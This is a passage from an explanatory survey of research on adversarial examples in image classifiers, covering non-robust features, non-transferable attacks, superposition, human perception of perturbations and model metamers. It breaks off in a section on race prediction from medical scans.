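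Wallace interpreted these results as distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's answers. He also showed that distillation works even when the data contains no real pattern. A small network memorised random labels for 32 points, and a second network, trained only on adversarial examples made against the first, recovered 23 of the 32 labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that their results hold across different network designs, so the second network cannot be copying the first one's weights and must be learning features from it, as they had hypothesized. If the first network's weak points had nothing to do with real cats and dogs, the second would learn only useless features and fail on new photographs. It passes that test in the photograph experiments, which are stricter than the 32-point example because they measure accuracy on pictures that neither network trained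 on, whereas the 32 points were the first network's own training data.

Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels does not prove that the signal is invisible, because a visible cue in his unaltered pictures, such as a green background, could carry the information. The case for an imperceptible signal depends on the limit on pixel changes and on the fixed labels, which make the visible content misleading.

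Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how a faint change can hold so much information. They studied a small two-class network whose training pictures $x_n$, with labels $y_n=\pm1$, are nearly orthogonal, meaning that they hardly overlap as lists of numbers. After long training, the network classifies a new picture $z$ by the sign of

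$$f(z)=\sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle,$$

where $\langle x_n,z\rangle$ measures the overlap between two pictures and the $\lambda_n$ are positive weights. The most effective attack on $f$ adds or subtracts a little of $\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n$. This is a blend of all the training pictures, positive for one class and negative for the other. It looks like noise, but it contains what the network learned about both classes.

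A second network that trains on the attacked pictures, with new labels $\hat y_n$, then classifies by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n a_n\,\hat y_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n a_n}\;+\;\frac{\epsilon\, f(z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where the $a_n$ are again positive weights and $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack. The first term comes from the visible content with its wrong labels, and the second is the first network's own score, rescaled. With random labels, the contributions to the first term partly cancel. For a test picture that overlaps slightly with all $N$ training pictures, the first term shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the second only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With enough pictures, the faint signal therefore decides the answer.

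The argument also holds when the attack alters random noise instead of photographs. The second network can then classify photographs without having trained on any, so its accuracy can't come from objects in the background of its training images.

The proof does not, however, distinguish robust from non-robust signals. For the hardest test, in which the labels are always wrong, Kumano and colleagues also had to assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. Later that year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) dropped the requirement that the pictures hardly overlap, but its proof needs a network whose width grows with the square of the number of input values per picture. That square is over nine million for CIFAR-10, though about 100 units were enough in their tests on artificial data.

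### What the accuracy figures measure

The experiments count strongly against the idea that adversarial examples are only a product of overfitting. If a classifier's fragile responses came from accidental patterns in its training pictures, a second network trained on those responses would learn the same accidents, which would not help it on new photographs. But the fixed-label network classified 43.7% of new photographs correctly, so at least some of the signals are real regularities in the pictures.

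Training on the robustified data made networks more robust even though the network design and training method stayed the same, so those two cannot be the whole cause of adversarial vulnerability. Engstrom and colleagues are careful not to claim that the data alone are responsible. The results also do not show how a network stores these signals. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to features that share overlapping directions inside the network.

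These figures do not measure how much an ordinary classifier relies on fragile signals when it classifies an ordinary photograph. Dividing 63.3% by 95.3% gives about two thirds, but that is not the share of the classifier's accuracy that comes from fragile signals. An adversarially trained network, which makes much less use of them, reaches 90.8% on the same test. Since 63.3% and 90.8% add up to far more than 100%, the two kinds of signal must often identify the same pictures correctly. An ordinary network has both available, and its accuracy does not show how much it relies on each.

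The fixed-label network's preference for the faint signal is more direct evidence, but it comes from unusual pictures. The attack had spent 100 steps pushing the fragile signals towards one class, and they may be weaker in ordinary photographs. Similarly, the drop to 0.0% under attack shows that fragile signals can outweigh everything else when an adversary controls them. To measure how much a network relies on these signals in ordinary photographs, researchers would have to neutralise them in ordinary test photographs and count how many of its answers change.

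### The claim about faithful explanations

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human-meaningful ...". This bears directly on audits. A faithful explanation has to include the signals that produced the answer. If some of those signals mean nothing to people, the explanation must either include something meaningless or leave out part of the cause. They propose changing the training so that the model learns features people can follow, instead of adjusting the explanation afterwards.

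The first half of this argument is solid for attacked pictures. If a classifier answers "cat" for an attacked picture of a dog, an explanation that points to the dog's ears and fur misses what changed the classifier's answer. For ordinary photographs, its strength depends on how much classifiers rely on imperceptible signals there, which the experiments did not measure.

The argument's weaker premise is that fragile signals mean nothing to people. In the experiments, people looking at the altered pictures see the original class, so the signals are imperceptible, but they may still be possible to describe in human concepts. Nobody in these experiments studied the perturbations at length, enlarged them or tried to describe them.

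Some later evidence suggests that such work can succeed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged perturbations from many networks to reduce noise, and distinct frog shapes appeared. The paper notes that recognisable shapes may not be the only reason perturbations mislead networks. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed Goh's pictures of fragile linear features as progress towards visualising non-robust features.

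It is therefore safer to make only the narrower claim from the two-signal example, that an explanation limited to recognisable parts can leave out signals that affect the answer. The proposed remedy also lowers accuracy by more than four percentage points on CIFAR-10, so a developer who cares mainly about accuracy has a reason to keep the fragile features.

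## Evidence that some adversarial examples have other causes

The 2019 experiments show that some adversarial examples change signals that predict the label. Others may work differently, and Engstrom and colleagues say they did not intend to claim that "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs". An attack might exploit a quirk of one trained network, or the way a network stores features that people understand well.

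### Attacks that fool only one network

Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples without any predictive signal. He attacked a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, and trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each step of his attack changed the picture $x$ to lower

$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $f$ the network under attack, $f_i$ the others, $y$ the true label and $y_{\text{target}}$ the wrong one. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong answer, and the second keeps the other ten on the right one. A signal that really predicts "cat" should sway all eleven networks, so an attack that sways only one has probably found something peculiar to it.

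Nakkiran then tested the pictures on a newly trained ResNet-18. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, ordinary attacks produced the intended wrong answer in the new network 52.1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for his attacks. His attacks still fooled the network they were made for 98.6% of the time. When he instead limited the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and altered pictures to 2.5, ordinary attacks transferred 82.5% of the time and his 1.7%.

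He also repeated the fixed-label experiment, in which every attacked picture carries the label of the next class. A network trained on his 8/255 pictures matched only 2.5% of the true test labels but 75.9% of the shifted ones, so it had learned to give the visible shapes the wrong labels. Ordinary attacks of the same size gave 23.7% and 40.4%, so even then the network learned more from the visible content than from the faint signal. In 2019, the faint signal had produced more than twice as many matches as the visible content. Which of the two a network learns more from evidently depends on the form and size of the attack.

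Nakkiran's perturbations might still contain a weak signal despite the 2.5% score, because the misleading shapes could have outweighed it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Jennifer Crawford and colleagues avoided this problem by also choosing the labels at random. Their network scored 11.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, while ordinary attacks with random labels had given 62.0%.

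This result also weakens Wallace's explanation of the 2019 experiments, which was that a second network learns from any labels that match the first network's answers. Nakkiran's labels also matched the first network's answers, but the second network learned almost nothing from them. Engstrom and colleagues made this point in their reply to Wallace.

Nakkiran's other example is a data set in which, he argues, no predictive signal is fragile. Each picture is entirely black or entirely white, with slight noise in every pixel, and one label in ten is wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule still separates black pictures from white ones if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures was robust after one pass through the data. By the time it fit 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, changing each pixel by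 0.01 reversed its answer on almost every test picture. Nakkiran's intuition is that the network had to become extremely sensitive to small differences to memorise the wrong labels.

In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted both examples. They said their thesis is that fixing such flaws would not end adversarial vulnerability, because the non-robust predictive features would remain. They added that the black and white squares make the network vulnerable only when the labels are noisy and the network overfits.

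To measure how often ordinary attacks exploit such flaws, Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. They scored each attack by dividing how far it moved this average by the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. At a score of 1, the attack changes the other networks' outputs as much as replacing a real picture of a dog with one of a cat would. At a score near 0, it barely changes them, and the paper calls the example an "adversarial bug". The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10.

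| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks on ordinary networks mostly find bugs, while attacks of size 8/255, a common limit in this research, hardly ever do. The 2019 explanation therefore fits strong attacks much better than weak ones. The percentages for adversarially trained networks look high partly because few small attacks on them succeed.

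Small changes to a picture also undo bugs more easily than ordinary attacks. Crawford's team took attacks of size 16/255 and slightly cropped, rotated, mirrored or recoloured the attacked pictures. Pictures altered by ordinary attacks kept the same wrong label 95.1% of the time. Those altered by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to their true label.

The third column of the table has the best evidence that bugs and fragile features have separate causes. Sharpness-aware training is designed to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. It greatly reduced the share of bugs at small attack sizes. But the average straight-line distance an attacker needed to change these networks' predictive features was 0.38, the same as for ordinary networks. For adversarially trained networks, it was 1.61.

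The score cannot distinguish a pattern in the data from a flaw that all five networks share, because it counts an attack as using a predictive feature whenever the other networks respond to it.

### Robust signals among the fragile ones

Attacks that do transfer may carry more familiar signals than they appear to. Goh measured how much ordinary, robust signal gets into the random-label data. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class, because he could verify exactly that they were robust to changes of up to 0.25. A new linear classifier trained on the random-label pictures using only these features scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures.

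Engstrom and colleagues gave a small example of how a robust feature can leak in this way. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are real cats, at 1.1 after the attack, and half are dogs, at −0.9. The average is 0.1, so the feature now points weakly towards the right class. If every picture has the wrong label, all the pictures labelled "cat" are dogs at −0.9, and the feature points the wrong way. Goh's result on the fixed-label data is consistent with this, as his ten features scored only 6.81% there, which is worse than guessing.

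Goh compares the 23.5% accuracy of ten robust features with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet score. The network trained on random-label CIFAR-10 pictures scored 63.3%, about 53 points better than guessing. The ten robust features alone scored 13.5 points better than guessing, roughly a quarter of the network's gain. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound because robust features from a deep network might recover more. The random-label result is therefore poor evidence of how much the network learned from fragile signals, and the fixed-label result is better evidence.

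*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) contrasts two possibilities for what the fragile signals represent. They might be artefacts of the data set that have nothing to do with the visible object, or they might be small pieces of familiar patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which a faint change can alter while the shape of the dog stays intact. The paper calls features of the second kind "entangled" with robust ones.

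To test for entanglement, they trained classifiers on attacked pictures with wrong labels, so that the classifiers would learn mainly from fragile features. They then tested the classifiers on robustified pictures, which were rebuilt from the features of adversarially trained networks. If the fragile features were unrelated to the robust ones, the classifiers should do no better than chance. ImageNet-9 in the table is a low-resolution dataset with nine classes, and the ranges cover networks with four degrees of adversarial training.

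| Training labels | Robustified CIFAR-10 | Robustified ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4–23.4% | 24.3–31.4% |
| Fixed and wrong | 11.1–14.3% | 21.8–24.4% |
| Guessing, with equally common classes | 10% | 11.1% |

Leakage of the kind Goh measured could explain the results in the first row. The second row avoids this problem because robust features there count against the right answer, but its CIFAR-10 scores are only just above chance. The ImageNet-9 result is more convincing, at about twice chance.

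The test also assumes that robustified pictures contain no fragile signals, but Crawford's team found that they do. Those signals might be part of the robust features themselves, or rebuilding the pictures might leave stray ones behind. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with these tools.

Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks built on an ordinary ResNet-50 mostly failed against networks of other designs, while attacks built on a mildly robust ResNet-50 succeeded far more often. The mildly robust network had trained against changes of only about 1/16 in straight-line distance, and transfer declined again with much stronger adversarial training. This finding fits the idea of entanglement well. If attacks transferred only because of features that adversarial training removes, an adversarially trained network should be a poor source of attacks.

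If entanglement is common, people could describe at least some fragile features. For example, "whisker texture" would be a good name for one, even though the perturbation that changes it looks like noise.

### Training without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether fragile features help networks that learn without labels. They tested three such methods. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. They trained networks by each method, and by ordinary supervised learning, on two versions of CIFAR-10, one meant to contain only fragile features and the other only robust ones.

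The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activity and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures. Across the four methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust pictures and 0.307 for the fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the fragile pictures had a ratio of 0.645 under supervised learning but less than 0.15 under contrastive learning and diffusion. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

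Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and liken them to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training pictures to trigger a label. The comparison goes too far, because fragile features help a supervised network classify unaltered photographs, which contain no planted pattern. Contrastive learning and the other two methods also train without labels, so little in their training favors a faint signal over the visible content. Their low scores reflect what these methods extract from a picture as well as what the picture contains.

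Each training method also appears to have its own fragile features. When Li's team extracted them from a contrastive network, training on the resulting pictures gave 60.0% accuracy with the contrastive method and 18.7% with the supervised one. But the methods overlap somewhat. Standard contrastive attacks left a classifier at 70.3% accuracy, while a simplified version that only pushed the network's internal activity away from its original value reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

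The same paper questions whether training on robustified pictures makes networks robust. Networks trained on one version of these pictures kept 3.5% accuracy with supervised learning and 0.2% with contrastive learning under AutoAttack, a stricter set of standard attacks, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Li and colleagues infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. Crawford's team responds that fragile features re-emerge in networks trained on such pictures, so the low scores do not show that networks would still be vulnerable if all their features were robust.

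### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition offers an explanation that needs no unreadable pattern at all. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but stores three features, "dog", "cat" and "wheel", along the directions

$$v_{\text{dog}}=(1,0),\qquad v_{\text{cat}}=(0,1),\qquad v_{\text{wheel}}=(-0.6,\,0.8).$$

The layer's activity $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount $a_i$ of that feature in the picture. To read a feature back, the network multiplies $h$ by the feature's direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

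$$v_j^\top h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the true amount of feature $j$. The rest is interference from other features whose directions overlap with that of feature $j$. Here "wheel" has an overlap of 0.8 with "cat" and −0.6 with "dog".

Take a picture with 0.6 of dog, 0.5 of cat and no wheel. An attacker adds just 0.1 of wheel.

| | Dog reading | Cat reading | Wheel reading |
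|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| After | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The network now outputs "cat", even though the amounts of dog and cat in the picture haven't changed. If "wheel" had its own dimension, the extra 0.1 wouldn't have affected either reading.

An attacker can do better by changing all three features at once. The most efficient attack changes each feature in proportion to $v_i^\top(v_{\text{cat}}-v_{\text{dog}})$, which is −1 for dog, +1 for cat and +1.4 for wheel. The largest change is therefore to wheel, which has nothing to do with either answer. A total change of 0.051 in straight-line distance is enough to make the cat reading higher than the dog reading, even though the picture still contains more dog (0.574) than cat (0.526).

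A network can tolerate these overlaps because most features are absent from most pictures. If wheels seldom appear with cats or dogs, the interference rarely matters, and the network can store an extra feature. Real layers may store thousands of features, so an attacker can change many of them by a tiny amount each. If 1,000 features each have an overlap of 0.05 with "cat", raising each by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the cat reading. People looking for the cause would see many tiny, unrelated changes, which may be why perturbations look like noise.

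### Tests of the superposition account

The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied small networks that compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

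Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended these tests in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their networks represented 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability at the point where features settle into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In their comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust networks often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

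The evidence from real networks is much less direct, because nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18 or control how it stores them. Gorton and Lewis instead used sparse autoencoders, which reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones, as one would expect if the robust networks had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but that is a fairly weak argument when the measure is this indirect.

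They also found that a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary components in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks work through many small interferences, though any input unlike the training data might also activate unusual components.

Stevinson and colleagues made more precise predictions. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, as in the dog and cat example, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack. Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the directions calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty. When every class had its own dimension,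 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson's team then studied vision transformers trained on photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the output. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". They tested whether overlaps between the class directions predict such side effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

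The figure of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it appears, because two dimensions offer few ways to move towards "car" and away from "truck", and this largely determines the side effects on the other eight classes. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional networks.

The researchers also tested a network without the narrow layer, which is closer to ordinary practice. Increasing weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between classes can therefore matter even without a deliberately narrow layer, but it explained little in the network with 29 effective dimensions. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

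### Mixtures left over from training

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li proposed a related theory in *Feature Purification* (2020), which models each picture as a combination of a few features from a long list. In their theory, a unit in the network learns a useful feature during ordinary training, along with tiny amounts of many others, which they call a dense mixture.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on "ear" and 0.01 on each of 10,000 other features. An ordinary picture contains only a few of these other features, so the small weights hardly affect the unit's output. An attacker who raises all 10,000 features by 0.005 adds 0.5 to the output. Adversarial training "purifies" the unit by removing the small weights and leaving the weight on "ear" mostly as it was.

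Allen-Zhu and Li proved that ordinary training leaves a two-layer network vulnerable to small attacks and that adversarial training protects it against every attack of the same size. They illustrated the principle with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The math resembles that of superposition, but the overlap between features is a byproduct of training and could build up even in a network with enough capacity to represent each feature separately.

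### What the accounts predict

| Cause | Transfer between networks | Training a new network on attacked pictures | Larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive signals in the data | Common where networks learn the same signals | Works on ordinary pictures | Still vulnerable, as the signals stay useful |
| Quirks of one network | Rare | Fails | No clear prediction |
| Superposition | Common where networks arrange features alike | Works, according to Gorton and Lewis | Safer if dimensions grow faster than stored features |
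| Dense mixtures | Common where the mixtures agree | Works only if the mixtures reflect useful features | Still vulnerable without adversarial training |

Stevinson's team tested the prediction about transfer directly. They trained pairs of small networks from different starting weights and varied how the features occurred together in the data. When features were independent, the two networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When features followed a strict cyclic pattern, the two networks arranged them almost identically and 98% of attacks transferred.

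Transfer therefore cannot show which account is right, because either a shared signal in the data or a shared arrangement of features would produce it. Crawford's score would not distinguish between the two. The 5% result also suggests that some bugs in Nakkiran's sense could come from interference in networks that happen to arrange their features differently.

The superposition account has more difficulty explaining how networks learn from attacked pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn, but they report no experiment on this. In the two-dimensional example, a network trained on dogs with a little extra wheel, all labelled "cat", might learn that wheels indicate cats, but that would not help it recognise a cat in an ordinary photograph, which has no wheel. The 43.7% accuracy from fixed wrong labels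 is easier to explain if the perturbations contain something that real cats also have. An explanation based on dense mixtures has the same problem unless the mixtures reflect regularities in the data.

Stevinson's results on an artificial task support the superposition explanation of adversarial examples. With the number of dimensions fixed, networks became less robust as the researchers added classes. The theory doesn't firmly predict how size affects the robustness of photograph classifiers, because a larger one could use its extra dimensions to store more features, and no one can yet count those features. If the data explanation is right, a larger network should keep using non-robust features as long as they lower its loss.

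### What an auditor could explain

Suppose an auditor has to explain why a network classified a dog as a cat. If interference among readable features caused the error, a complete list of those features could in principle explain it. In the two-dimensional example, anyone who knows the three directions and the three changes can calculate the new readings and show that the wheel accounted for about half of the shift.

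An auditor would need to know the overlaps between the features as well as their names. The list would also have to include faint activations, which auditors are likely to ignore as noise. In a real network, the explanation might have hundreds of small terms that are each readable but nearly impossible to take in as a whole.

If the cause is a predictive pattern that nobody can read, the same calculation would underestimate the change in the network's answer, and adding more readable features to the list would not fix this. The entangled features described by Springer and colleagues are easier to deal with, since an auditor who noticed that whisker texture was missing could add it. A quirk of one network would also lead to an underestimate, but the quirk would matter mainly when someone is searching for it.

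In Stevinson's vision transformer with 29 effective dimensions, the readable class directions predicted an attack's side effects with a correlation of only 0.14. That calculation used only the ten classes in the last layer, so readable features in earlier layers might account for much of what the class directions failed to predict.

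## Whether people can perceive, name or learn what the models use

Research on image classifiers mostly assumes that people cannot see the faint signals, because the altered pictures look unchanged to the researchers who made them. Psychologists have tested this assumption on volunteers, with less clear-cut results. Models that read medical scans or play chess provide another kind of evidence, because nobody attacked them and in some cases people tried to learn what a model had found.

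### Brief glimpses and faint changes

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered images to fool ten networks at once and showed the results to people. They first blurred the networks' input to imitate the human eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its view. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, which was visible but generally did not change what someone with time to look would call the picture.

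Each of 38 volunteers saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut the viewing short, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Any visible smudge might have this effect, so the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which hardly affected networks. Of the same 35, 22 did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down, as did 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes and 23 of the 32 who sorted broccoli and cabbage.

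In another condition, both answers on offer were wrong. A volunteer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, people chose the attack's target significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance. This is better evidence than the error rates, because simply degrading a picture would not make people favour one wrong answer over the other.

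*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the attacks raised errors under brief viewing by 4 to 9 percentage points. Its 38 participants were split among the three pairs of classes exactly as in the 2018 study, so this may be a second analysis of the same data and not a replication. When 50 other people sorted pictures of cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made more errors on attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%). Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations covering up informative parts of the picture.

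The team's newer experiments avoid this problem. In one, 389 people compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. For example, they might see an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 brightness steps, people picked the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People's choices also depended on which of the two classes they were asked about, so they were not just picking the cleaner picture. Two variants, with 389 and 396 people, also found a bias in the direction the networks predicted. Averaged over changes of 2 to 16 steps, the bias in the three experiments was roughly 3 to 7 percentage points.

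An effect of this size is real but of little use to any one person, and an auditor looking at a single picture would practically be guessing. If every answer is right 52% of the time and the answers are independent, a majority vote needs about 1,700 answers to identify the favoured picture with 95% reliability.

Familiar features such as edges and textures may partly sway people, even if nobody notices changes to them at this strength. Participants preferred perturbations built on a vision transformer to those built on a convolutional network, and the transformer's perturbations contained more edges. On individual pairs, the preference correlated only weakly with edge strength (0.16). Elsayed and colleagues had informally noticed that their attacks broke up or sharpened edges and changed textures.

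### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told volunteers that a machine had labelled each picture and asked them to guess its label. They asked people to label the pictures themselves in only one of the eight experiments. Five experiments used "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but that a network labels confidently, such as an orange-yellow blob that it classifies as a bagel. The other three used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects.

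They emphasised the share of people who beat chance, which was at least 81% in all eight experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure doesn't show how often people agree with the network. With 48 labels, two matches in 48 pictures are enough to beat chance, so by this measure about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. They instead used the same data to calculate the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

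| Task | People analysed | Share who beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the label out of 48 | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", 48 labels | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
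| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, two labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects, two labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Overall agreement was above chance in every experiment, but nobody in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the pictures. A few pictures also accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. For 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance.

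Dujmović and colleagues then tested what people were relying on. They showed 200 people ten of the fooling images with four labels each, so guessing would match the network's label 25% of the time. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% when the wrong labels shared something visible with the picture. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The network was over 99% confident in its answer with all 1,000 labels available. People evidently saw the colour and the curve, which ruled out most random labels, but not whatever made the network choose "volcano".

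Agreement also depended heavily on the choice of image. When the researchers used the least convincing of five fooling images for each class, people scored significantly below chance, although the network was just as confident. The researchers also generated new static-like images to fool two networks and asked people which of three images matched a label. People performed at chance, and their results were not reliably better for any single image. The static-like images used by Zhou and Firestone had been easier, perhaps because many contain a small object near the centre that is visible on very close inspection.

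Zhou and Firestone report that accuracy on the static-like images rose during the experiment, and they suggest that training might help people read them. But there were only eight trials, and all eight images stayed on the screen, so people may have improved by ruling out the images they had already used. Neither they nor Dujmović and colleagues trained participants at length, so chance performance at first sight is poor evidence that nobody could learn the signal.

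The two teams also disagree about why people can't decipher some adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone attribute the faintest perturbations to the limits of human eyesight, since some are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. For visible perturbations, they conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the wrong label if the attack transfers widely and fools a system that matches people on ordinary pictures. Dujmović and colleagues reply that one algorithm can produce both readable and unreadable images, so eyesight can't be the main explanation. They also tested people on 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People again scored below chance when the alternatives were similar-looking. Two networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, while a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time.

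People beat chance on these pictures when the alternatives were random, so a weak form of the conjecture still holds. For an auditor, the more useful result is that agreement among networks does not show that their answer is based on a human concept.

### Pictures that only the model recognises

A network can also respond to a picture in which people recognize nothing. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with a photograph and a field of random noise. They recorded the network's internal activity for the photograph at one layer, then adjusted the noise until it produced nearly the same activity there. The activity at every later layer then matched too, so the network gave the adjusted noise, called a model metamer, the same label as the photograph.

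Volunteers assigned each metamer to one of 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. When 22 people were tested on metamers from five standard networks, recognition fell as the researchers matched later layers, and it was close to chance for the last ones. The wrong answers had no reliable pattern. Results were similar for five networks trained on larger collections (21 people) and for several trained without labels. Speech-recognition networks also gave similar results, with 20 people hearing their metamers mostly as noise.

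This is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses features people lack. A model that sorted pictures only by average brightness would be using a familiar concept, but its metamer for a snowy landscape could be bright static, which nobody would recognise as snow. Metamers reflect what a model ignores as well as what it uses, and what it ignores may include everything a person would look for. Feather and colleagues make a similar point about hearing. People use statistics of a sound averaged over time, but sounds matched to speech only on those statistics are not recognisable as speech.

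Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's metamers, and their success rate closely tracked people's. Much of the mismatch between networks and people is therefore specific to the individual network. In that respect, metamers resemble Nakkiran's attacks that do not transfer between networks more than they resemble a concept that machines share and people lack.

Adversarial training made metamers clearly more recognisable for all five adversarially trained image networks in the first tests, whereas training on random noise of the same size did not. This partly supports the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues to make models understandable through their training, but metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than ordinary photographs. A network's resistance to attack was also a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Among 25 adversarially trained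 networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two further networks were about equally robust, but one produced much more recognisable metamers. That network smoothed its internal representation of the picture before shrinking it, which prevents spurious fine patterns.

### Race in medical scans

A model can find a signal in medical scans that experts miss, even without an adversarial attack. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. The final version was published as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022). The researchers measured success by the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives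 1.

| Information used | Score for Black patients |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, same collection as in training | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays, different collection | 0.96–0.98 |
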